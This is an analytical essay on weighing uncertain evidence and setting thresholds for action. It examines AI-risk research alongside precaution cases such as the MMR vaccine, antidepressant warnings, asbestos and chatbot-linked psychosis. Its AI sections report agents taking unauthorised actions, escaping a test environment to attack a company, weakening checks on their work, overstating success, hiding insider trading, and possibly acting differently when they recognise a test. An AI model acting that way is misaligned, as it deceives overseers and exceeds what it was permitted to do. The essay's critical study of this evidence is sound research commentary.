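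Many real arguments mix the two structures. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) describes a chain in which capable systems develop goals that differ from human goals, seek power to achieve them and end up disempowering people. The step about goals can happen in two ways. In *specification gaming*, a system satisfies the literal terms of its objective but not the purpose behind it. In *goal misgeneralisation*, a system learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but not afterwards. Having two routes makes that step more likely, but it doesn't make the later steps more likely.

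### Five evidence streams that overlap

| Evidence stream | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical arguments | Most goals are easier to achieve with more resources and without being switched off | They assume that AI systems will pursue goals consistently |
| Analogies | Schools that teach to the test | People and institutions may differ from AI systems in the relevant way |
| Laboratory tests | A model acts against instructions in an invented office | The scenario may invite the behaviour |
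| Incidents | An agent breaks rules while doing a real task | Nobody knows how many similar tasks went well |
| Expert surveys | Researchers estimate the chance of disaster | Experts may all be relying on the same theory |

The theory and the surveys overlap most. Hadshar interviewed six researchers who work on existential risk from AI, and no sceptics. Several said that evidence from existing systems was only a small part of their reason for concern. One put the weight of conceptual arguments at 60%, while admitting that the figure was a guess. Treating such opinions as separate evidence therefore counts the conceptual arguments twice. In a larger 2023 survey by Hadshar's organisation, AI Impacts, AI researchers' median estimate of the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5%. This matches Carlsmith's original figure but does little to confirm it, since some respondents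 had probably read the same arguments.

Laboratory tests depend on the theory too, because researchers often build scenarios in which the theory predicts misbehaviour. But a test can fail to produce the predicted behaviour, so it adds evidence that an opinion doesn't. Incidents depend on the theory least, because nobody arranged them to support it.

### What Hadshar found in 2023, and what has changed

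Hadshar called the evidence "concerning but inconclusive". The evidence for specification gaming was strong, though none of the examples was catastrophic. In one, an AI agent in a boat-racing game drove in circles hitting targets for points, repeatedly crashing, instead of finishing the race. In another, a healthcare system in real use had learned to predict patients' costs, and rated Black patients as less sick than they were because hospitals spent less on them.

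There were few examples of goal misgeneralisation, and all came from demonstrations. In one, researchers trained an agent on mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner, and the agent later went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. For power-seeking, Hadshar found strong theoretical arguments, including mathematical proofs about certain idealised agents, but no convincing case outside toy environments.

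That absence was very weak evidence of safety, because the systems of 2023 may have been too limited to seek power. Suppose there was a 5% chance of seeing a real case by then if the worry is justified, and a 2% chance if it isn't. Seeing none then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.97.

By 2026 AI agents had caused real incidents. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), refers to several from AISI itself and from AI companies. Agents told only to complete a cybersecurity test took unauthorised actions, some against real systems outside the test. OpenAI has published accounts of one incident in which its agents escaped an isolated test environment and attacked another company.

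These incidents are much better evidence of specification gaming with real victims than existed in 2023. They are weaker evidence of power-seeking, because the agents apparently sought access in order to pass a test, and no published account shows one trying to keep control afterwards. But the theory predicts that systems will acquire access because it helps with some other goal, so the incidents fit it on a small scale. They provide little information about the later steps in Carlsmith's chain, such as whether people would fail to stop a much larger attempt.

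### Lessons from a chimp

Researchers call an AI system *scheming* when it covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers did not intend. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares the evidence for scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. All twelve authors worked at AISI, so the criticism comes from people whose job is to take such risks seriously.

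The chimpanzee Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Researchers who lived with the apes collected such moments without asking how often they would occur by chance. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every session with a chimpanzee called Nim and counted the signs. The trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim. His longest "sentence" was 16 signs long, and in it he begged for an orange. Funding for the field collapsed after Terrace published the results.

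Summerfield and colleagues see the same reliance on anecdotes in research on scheming. In one often-repeated story, GPT-4 decides to hire a worker online and pretends to be blind so that the worker will solve a puzzle for it, but a researcher had suggested the hiring site and did the browsing.

Summerfield and colleagues also criticise missing or inadequate controls. In one experiment, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, then presented its compliance as a warning that models might hide their abilities. The result is equally compatible with the model simply following instructions. In other experiments, a model receives two conflicting instructions, one of which is to shut down. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same conflict in a harmless scenario, such as choosing which dessert to recommend. If the model wavers just as much over desserts, its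 wavering over shutdown is not evidence of self-preservation.

They also complain that researchers lack a clear theory of what would count as scheming and describe models as "pretending" or "willing" without justification. They add that a small, close-knit group wrote most of the papers, which raises the same problem as counting several papers from one laboratory as separate confirmations. The critics don't claim that scheming is impossible or even unlikely in future models.

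Some of the criticised researchers had claimed less than later readers assumed. One team's model traded on inside information and then concealed having done so. The team called this an "existence proof", which requires only one good example, and declined to say how often it would happen in practice. Summerfield and colleagues accept that many papers state their limits, but point out that others cite the examples as firmer evidence than those papers claimed.

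The objection to using mental language about AI matters less if the concern is the damage AI could do. Hadshar had already suggested that a capable system which behaves as if it has the wrong goal is misaligned for practical purposes, whatever is going on inside it. The simple explanation of Nim's behavior was that he had learned to get treats without learning language. Summerfield and colleagues note that this resembles *reward hacking*, in which an AI agent satisfies a task's checks but not its intent. The explanation was fatal to the claim that apes can talk, but it describes one way AI systems could defeat their users' purposes.

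AI researchers can also add the missing controls more easily than Terrace could, because they can rerun a model thousands of times with one sentence changed.

### Counting misbehaviour in 2026

AISI has since published its own counts in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which defines cheating as breaking a task's rules or going outside its scope to reach the goal by a shortcut. The label doesn't necessarily imply an intention to deceive. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested five models and that all of them tried to cheat in some cybersecurity tests without being prompted to. This answers part of the complaint about contrived scenarios. AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more often, which is evidence against the view that greater capability alone makes misbehaviour more frequent.

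The headlines used less careful language. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* covered a UK evaluation under a headline about agents going "rogue" with "a heap of deception".

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for safety, recorded how often agents cheated in 25 scenarios involving ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists rates for 20 models, including 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The test clearly distinguishes Opus 5.5 from Gemini 3.8 Flash, but does not reliably distinguish it from Gemini 4 Neon. Gray Swan funds its public tests itself, but also sells private tests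 to AI developers.

Unlike anecdotes, these rates have a denominator, but it consists of scenarios that Gray Swan wrote. Converting them into a rate for everyday use would require knowing how often real tasks offer similar opportunities to cheat. A low rate on one test also doesn't guarantee a low rate on another. In AISI's simulations, the earlier GPT-6 Astra took unauthorised actions more often than previous OpenAI models. The two results don't contradict each other, because the versions and tasks differed and AISI had turned off safeguards meant to block such actions.

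In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) looked at 8,600 real sessions of people using AI agents to write software. In a public collection, 1.9% of sessions contained severe cases of an agent weakening checks on its work without permission, and 1.8% contained severe cases of an agent overstating its success. In sessions from Zhang's own organisation, Transluce, the rates were 0.0% and 0.1%. The two sets of sessions differed in users, tasks and models, so neither pair of figures is a general rate for coding agents.

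Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 incidents that users reported in public posts, of which 3.4% were severe. According to the site, these reports are not verified. Like the Human Line Project's total, the count can't be turned into a rate.

Company disclosures are more reliable about whether an event happened, since a company has little reason to invent an embarrassing one, but they are a poor guide to how often such events happen. Faisal reports that OpenAI confirmed its part in the attack on another company five days after the victim made it public. Incidents without an outside victim may never become known.

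Several of these counts may share an error in detection, because AISI, Zhang and Reward Hacking in the Wild all used language models to label misbehaviour. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns that both human inspectors and language models can be unreliable at this. Efroni instead plants known loopholes in tasks so that a program can record whether an agent used them. This gives a reliable count for the planted loopholes but not for ones nobody anticipated.

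Inferring a risk of losing control of AI from a model's cheating on a test requires a further step. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) makes this inference in its headline. Some evidence supports it. *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026) reports an August finding by Anthropic that models which had learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. A low cheating rate is therefore somewhat reassuring, but the size of the effect in models that people actually use is a separate question.

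### When a model recognises a test

Tests from different laboratories may share another bias, because a model may behave differently when it detects signs of a test. Suppose two models never misbehave when they recognise a test, and otherwise behave as they would in real use. Model A would misbehave in 10% of real tasks and recognises 90% of tests, so it would misbehave in 1% of tests. Model B would misbehave in 4% of real tasks but recognises only 25% of tests, so it would misbehave in 3% of them. Model B would look three times as bad as model A, although it is less than half as likely to misbehave in real use. Ten laboratories using similarly recognisable tests would all rank the two models wrongly.

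The bias can also work in the other direction. If a scenario looks like fiction, a model may continue the story by playing the villain. Summerfield and colleagues suspect this happens in some experiments. An agent might also attack a real system because it treats everything it finds as part of an exercise. Since the direction of the bias is uncertain, researchers can't just adjust all test results upwards.

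Summerfield and colleagues also warn against concluding that the problem exists just because models can recognise tests when asked. In one study, models could often tell whether a transcript came from a test. That doesn't show that they notice they are being tested while doing a task, or that noticing changes what they do. Researchers could test this by giving a model the same task with and without signs that it is a test, then comparing its behaviour.

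The main advantage of Zhang's study is that it draws on records of real use, which largely avoid the problem that models may recognise tests. But most people who use a coding agent give it little opportunity to do large-scale damage. Researchers can therefore measure minor misbehaviour under natural conditions, but they still depend on tests to study the most dangerous actions.

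## False alarms, late warnings and when to act

Doctors, regulators and companies often have to decide what to do about a suspected harm before researchers have established whether it is real. The decision depends on more than the probability of harm, because acting needlessly can be much more or much less damaging than failing to act. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives two examples. A doctor may treat a patient for malaria even if malaria isn't very likely, because the disease can kill quickly. But a doctor wants to be almost certain that a suspicious patch on a lung is cancer before starting chemotherapy, because the treatment is so toxic.

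### The action threshold

Let *p* be the probability that a harm is real. If it isn't real, acting against it wastes an amount *C*. If it is real, acting prevents a net loss *L*, which is the harm avoided minus the cost of the action. On average, acting is better than doing nothing when:

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

Rearranging this gives the threshold:

*p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *L*)

*The threshold model revisited* describes Pauker and Kassirer's original medical version, in which *C* is what a healthy patient loses from unnecessary treatment and *L* is what a sick patient gains from treatment.

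The threshold is 50% if *L* equals *C* and 10% if *L* is nine times *C*, so it can make sense to act against a harm that probably isn't real. In the earlier example of shared bias, a reader put the probability of a claim at 29% after five evidence streams agreed. That reader should act if *L* is more than about 2.4 times *C*, and otherwise wait.

The threshold also depends on whether people can reverse the action. Suppose a study will settle the question in two years, and a measure costs one unit a year but prevents a net loss of nine units a year if the harm is real. If people can drop the measure when the study reports, starting now instead of waiting loses two units if the harm is not real and saves 18 if it is, so the threshold is 10%. If the measure will stay in place for 20 years whatever the study finds, starting now loses 20 units if the harm is not real and still saves 18 if it is,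 which raises the threshold to about 53%.

### Inductive risk

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists can't leave value judgements to other people. No evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We want to be surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*.

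In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) replied that scientists should report the probabilities of hypotheses, not accept or reject them. The same probability that a batch of vaccine contains no active polio virus might justify giving it to pet monkeys but not to children, so no single threshold for accepting the hypothesis suits both uses. Similarly, if a psychiatrist reports a 20% chance that chatbots trigger psychosis, a parent, a hospital and a legislature can each apply their own threshold for acting.

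Rudner anticipated this reply and argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 20% has accepted another hypothesis, that the probability is 20%. But a scientist can report a figure as provisional and explain how far new data might move it, so Rudner's argument does little to weaken the reply.

Douglas argues in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that scientists take inductive risks when they choose methods, classify data and interpret results, long before they have a probability to report. In animal studies of dioxin, for instance, a looser standard of statistical significance produces more false positives and fewer false negatives, and reducing both requires a better experiment.

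Research on chatbots involves many such choices. The Danish reviewers counted chatbot use as potentially harmful even if the chatbot was only the object of a delusion, which reduced the risk of missing a harm but made them more likely to include harmless cases. When the two clinicians rating ChatGPT's replies were one point apart, the analysis used the more favourable rating, which made missing a harm more likely. A legislator who sees only the final figures can't undo either choice.

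MacGillivray (2019), in *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference*, thinks scientists can deal with this by using several models and showing how the results vary, so that decision-makers can apply explicit values afterwards. MacGillivray also doubts that scientists have special authority to decide which social consequences matter most. The Danish reviewers could follow this advice by publishing one count under a strict standard and another under a loose one. But no team can report every combination of choices, so researchers still have to decide which to show.

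### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

People who fear overreaction and people who fear delay both cite past cases. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of a 2013 European Environment Agency report, Hansen and Tickner investigated 88 cases that critics had called needless regulation. Most of the cases came from a few books and reports by those critics. To count as a false alarm, a case had to involve actual regulation, and later evidence had to show with "high confidence" that the suspected risk did not exist. Only four of the 88 cases qualified.

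| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The other three false alarms concerned food irradiation, a maize disease and swine flu. The swine flu case is also an example of a failed convergence argument. In January 1976, 12 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill, and one died. The virus resembled the one that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919. According to one theory, major flu epidemics came every 11 years, so the next was due in 1977. According to another, dangerous strains returned after 60 or 70 years. New strains had also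 tended to appear late in one flu season and cause an epidemic in the next. These arguments all supported the same conclusion, but they relied on a short record of past epidemics.

President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. An adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the virus spread, but officials thought distributing it would then take too long. About 40 million people received the vaccine before the government suspended the programme in December, after reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease that was several times as common among vaccinated people. The epidemic never came, but Hansen and Tickner don't think the decision was clearly wrong, given what scientists knew and how many people could have died. Stockpiling would have been much easier to reverse, but officials had good reason to worry about delay, because in 1957 an epidemic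 had arrived before most of the vaccine was in use.

Hansen and Tickner's review doesn't support their conclusion that false alarms are rare compared with warnings that governments ignored. They started from a list of disputed alarms, so they have no count of all warnings, and the European Environment Agency had selected its cases of ignored warnings separately. Their definition of a false alarm also leaves out many damaging mistakes. For example, they classify Bendectin, the pregnancy drug wrongly blamed for birth defects, as an alarm that didn't lead to regulation, although its manufacturer stopped selling it in 1983 because of lawsuits.

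The classification first appeared in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that its criteria could label even a nonexistent risk as "real". Cox wrote that the criteria sometimes treated a reported association as proof of cause, or a regulator's deliberately cautious assumption as a measured value. Such criteria, together with the demand for high confidence before an alarm counts as false, would make false alarms hard to find.

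### False positives in cancer research

Epidemiologists have had a similar argument about their own field. In *False-positive results in cancer epidemiology*, Boffetta, McLaughlin and colleagues (2008) argued that the field was especially prone to false positives and that researchers exaggerated new findings. Their examples included reports linking coffee to pancreatic cancer and the insecticide DDT to breast cancer. They called for "epistemological humility" and wanted journals to make authors list their studies' weaknesses prominently.

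Blair, Saracci and colleagues replied in *Epidemiology, Public Health, and the Rhetoric of False Positives* (2009) that a few chosen examples couldn't show how common false positives were. They also found that the critics' own papers used similar language. One of those papers had reported an association between the chemical acrylonitrile and lung cancer that the critics now cited as an exaggerated false positive.

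Blair and colleagues point out that poor measurement often hides real effects. Suppose a workplace hazard raises the risk of lung cancer by 50%, and 20% of workers are exposed to it. If researchers correctly classify 80% of each group, exposed and unexposed, the apparent increase is only about 20%. A study of psychosis that relied on brief clinical notes to identify heavy chatbot users could miss a real effect in the same way.

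Demetriou, Straif and Vineis (2012), in *From testing to estimation*, tried to count false positives more systematically. They identified potential false-positive findings for 37 (7%) of the 509 agents that IARC had placed in Group 3, "not classifiable". This isn't the share of cancer warnings that were wrong, because researchers have hardly studied many Group 3 agents in people, and agents for which warnings proved correct are mostly in other groups.

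### The MMR vaccine

In February 1998 *The Lancet* published a paper by Andrew Wakefield and colleagues about 12 children with bowel problems and developmental disorders, mostly autism. In eight cases, parents or doctors linked the first behavioural symptoms to the combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR). These symptoms had begun within two weeks of the injection. Wakefield and his colleagues wrote that they had not proved a link, but at the press conference Wakefield recommended giving the three vaccines separately.

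The timing was very weak evidence. Children usually receive their first dose at about the age when parents begin to notice signs of autism. Suppose 600,000 British children had the vaccine each year, one in 200 was autistic, and parents first noticed signs at an even rate during the second and third years of life. Parents of about 58 children a year would first notice signs in the two weeks after the injection by coincidence. The 12 children were not a random sample either. The journalist Brian Deer later revealed that a lawyer preparing a case against the manufacturers had paid Wakefield, and that some of the children's families were involved in it.

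Large studies soon contradicted the claim. A Danish study of 537,303 children, published in 2002, found that vaccinated children had 0.92 times the autism risk of unvaccinated ones (95% confidence interval 0.68 to 1.24). Ten of Wakefield's co-authors withdrew the paper's interpretation in 2004. *The Lancet* retracted the whole paper in 2010, after the British medical regulator had found serious misconduct. Deer later showed that Wakefield had misrepresented the children's histories.

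In England, the share of children given the vaccine by their second birthday fell from about 92% in the mid-1990s to about 80% in 2003–04. Measles became established again in England and Wales by 2008. An outbreak centred on Swansea in 2012 and 2013 included about 1,200 reported cases and one death. Many of the patients were teenagers who had missed the vaccine as small children.

Hansen and Tickner classify MMR as an alarm without regulation, because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. That fits their definition, but it means a count of mistaken regulations can't measure the harm false alarms do. Blair and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, public health decisions never rest on a single study. But parents could act on newspaper reports without waiting for a committee. Avoiding the vaccine seemed cautious to them, although it exposed their children to a disease that can kill.

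### The antidepressant warnings

In October 2004 the FDA ordered its most prominent type of warning for antidepressants, stating that they increased suicidal thinking and behaviour in children and adolescents. The agency had much better evidence than Wakefield. It had pooled 24 placebo-controlled trials with more than 4,400 young patients. About 4% of those taking the drugs had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% of those taking a placebo. No one in the trials died by suicide. In 2007 the FDA extended the warning to young adults.

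The dispute is mainly about what happened next. In 2007 Robert Gibbons and colleagues reported that the US youth suicide rate rose 14% between 2003 and 2004, as doctors became more reluctant to prescribe the drugs. Critics replied that most of the fall in prescribing came in 2005, when the suicide rate fell slightly.

A larger study by Christine Lu and colleagues, published in the *BMJ* in 2014, used records from 11 US health plans. Compared with earlier trends, antidepressant use among adolescents was 31% lower in the second year after the warnings, and poisonings with psychiatric drugs were 22% higher. The number of suicides did not change significantly. Lu's team used the poisonings to estimate suicide attempts, but this measure misses most attempts. Catherine Barber and colleagues objected that better measures of self-harm showed no such rise. A 2024 review in *Health Affairs*, led by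 Lu's co-author Stephen Soumerai, concluded that the warnings had reduced care for depression and that suicides had increased. The trend studies can't fully separate the effects of the warnings from those of other changes in those years.

If Soumerai is right, the warning was accurate and still did more harm than good. In the threshold formula, *L* would then be negative, and no probability of harm would be high enough to justify the action. A National Academies report on risk assessment identifies the assumption that fails in such cases, that people can remove a suspected hazard without creating significant new risks. The Danish review found 38 patients whom chatbots had potentially harmed and 32 who seemed to use them constructively, so a warning that drove all of them away from chatbots could also leave some worse off.

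### Radio crime dramas and asbestos

In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), the psychologist Amy Orben describes a paediatrician who concluded in 1941 that more than half of the children she studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. Orben argues that such alarms follow a cycle. People worry about a new technology, politicians ask scientists for answers, and the scientists start again with new theories and methods. Before they have made much progress, another technology becomes the main worry. The debate over social media, for example, was still unsettled when chatbots arrived.

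Orben's account is a reason to expect exaggerated fears about chatbots, but it doesn't show that the earlier technologies were harmless. In many cases public attention moved on before researchers could find out.

Britain, by contrast, was slow to act on asbestos. According to the European Environment Agency's first collection of such cases, published in 2001, the British factory inspector Lucy Deane warned in 1898 that asbestos dust was harming workers. In 1906 a French report described about 50 deaths at an asbestos textile factory. Britain introduced dust controls in 1931, but only for parts of the industry. Richard Doll linked asbestos to lung cancer in 1955, and South African researchers linked it to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, in 1960. Britain banned the last type of asbestos in 1999, a century after Deane's warning. Mesothelioma usually takes decades to develop,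 so people were still dying from exposures that had ended long before.

The agency cites an estimate that the Netherlands could have avoided about 34,000 deaths and illnesses by banning asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993. Deane's observations alone would hardly have justified a ban in 1898, when asbestos also prevented fires. But better ventilation would have cost much less, so a far lower probability of harm would have justified it.

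People who doubt that chatbots cause psychosis tend to compare them with radio, while people who fear that they do might compare them with asbestos or tobacco. Anyone can find a suitable precedent after choosing a side, so neither comparison should change our estimate of the probability much.

### The evidence dilemma in AI policy

In January 2025, the first *International AI Safety Report*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired, described an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Early measures may prove unnecessary or ineffective, but waiting for strong evidence may leave society unprepared, especially if AI capabilities improve suddenly. The report mentions early-warning systems and rules that require specific safeguards once certain evidence of risk appears.

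*A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, is more demanding. It argues that a risk should meet a high standard of evidence before it justifies "highly committal policy". It also calls for research on *marginal risk*, which is how much AI adds to existing dangers.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that demanding too much evidence can prevent people from obtaining it. Companies control much of the information and have little reason to publish what embarrasses them. Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. Casper and colleagues add that researchers study what is easy to measure, so policies based only on existing evidence will neglect gradual or unprecedented harms. The shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine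 times before it was destroyed in 1986, and nine successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to 28% at the 95% confidence level.

They also compare recent calls for evidence with the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries' tactics for delaying regulation. As a test, they print unlabelled quotations, including one from a doctor's testimony to Congress about tobacco in 1965 and one from a 2024 letter by members of Congress about an AI bill. The quotations sound alike, but people would also ask for more evidence if a danger were imaginary, so the similarity is weak evidence about whether AI is dangerous. Tobacco, acid rain, ozone loss and climate change are also all cases where the harm was real. Casper and colleagues have a better argument about conflicts of interest. They report that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had undisclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect.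 Readers should know about such ties, but the ties don't make the article's argument wrong.

In a 2024 article, Bommasani's group set a high standard of evidence only for policies that are hard to reverse. Casper and colleagues mainly propose that governments start by making companies reveal more about risks. A reporting rule costs relatively little, and a legislature can repeal it, so someone who accepts the 2024 article could support such a rule on weak evidence. Bommasani and a partly different group moved closer to Casper's position in a 2025 article in *Science*. They recommended using policy to produce evidence, for instance through company disclosures, monitoring after release and legal protection for outside researchers.

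The remaining disagreement concerns expensive measures against dangers without precedent. In *AI Snake Oil*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimating the probability of disaster from highly capable AI is meaningless, because there are no past data to calibrate it. The lack of data is a good reason to distrust precise figures, but people still have to decide whether to act. Anyone who rejects a measure because the danger is too speculative is treating its probability as below the threshold for action, even without stating a number.

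### Responses to chatbot-related delusions

**Asking patients about chatbots** is the least burdensome response. In Aarhus University's account of the Danish review, Søren Dinesen Østergaard says that clinicians should discuss chatbots with their patients, and urges caution for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. The review did not establish causation, but asking takes only a minute or two and also improves the records that researchers need. Suppose that asking 1,000 patients takes 33 hours of staff time and, if chatbots do worsen psychosis, saves a net 300 hours by preventing hospital stays. The threshold for asking is then about a 10% probability that chatbots worsen psychosis. John Torous told Harvard University that chatbots very rarely trigger psychosis, but he also listed warning signs that clinicians could ask about, such as conversations of thousands of messages, a belief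 that the chatbot is sentient and perhaps talking to it by voice. He and Østergaard disagree about how often chatbots do harm, but they could ask patients the same questions.

**OpenAI's withdrawal of its flattering update** also had few drawbacks and was easy to reverse. The company released the update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began removing it three days later. It later explained that some expert testers had found the model's behaviour slightly off before the release, but other tests and users' ratings had looked good. OpenAI did not need to know whether flattery causes psychosis, because flattery also made the product worse. The benefit was limited, however, since Eugene Torres's week of delusional conversations with ChatGPT came in May, after the withdrawal. Larger changes to a chatbot can be harder on users. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, so many people protested that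 OpenAI quickly restored the older model for paying customers.

**State laws** vary much more in the burden they impose. A New York law that took effect in November 2025 requires companion chatbots to respond to signs of suicidal thinking and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a person. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, has similar rules and will require companies to report on their suicide-prevention measures every year from July 2027. Reminders may annoy users, and nobody has shown that they interrupt delusions. Ms A became ill even though ChatGPT had told her that it could not replace her brother. But annual reports could help researchers find out how often serious problems occur.

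In August 2025 Illinois prohibited companies from offering AI therapy without a licensed professional. If such therapy works, the ban could deny it to people who can't get other treatment. The ban also prevents researchers from observing ordinary use of AI therapy in the state. It would do little about the cases described so far, because most of the people involved were using general-purpose chatbots not sold as therapy. A ban therefore needs stronger evidence than a reporting rule does, and the evidence should concern therapy products in particular.

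**Lawsuits** are the slowest response and among the hardest to reverse. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, among other harms. OpenAI points to its protections for younger users and says it wants to work with states on industry-wide rules.

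| Response | Cost if chatbots don't cause or worsen psychosis | How easily people can reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians ask about chatbots | A minute or two per patient | Immediately |
| OpenAI withdraws an update | Small, though some users may prefer the old version | Within days |
| Reminders and reporting rules | Moderate compliance costs and some annoyance | By changing the law |
| Ban on AI therapy | Loss of any benefit from such therapy | By changing the law, but with less local evidence to guide the decision |
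| State lawsuits | Legal costs and possibly large payments | With difficulty after a judgment or settlement |

A lawsuit can begin before anyone has settled causation, because a court will examine the evidence before it decides. The states may also obtain internal documents and usage data that OpenAI has not published. If those records included comparable users who stayed well, they could help answer both the causal and the legal question.
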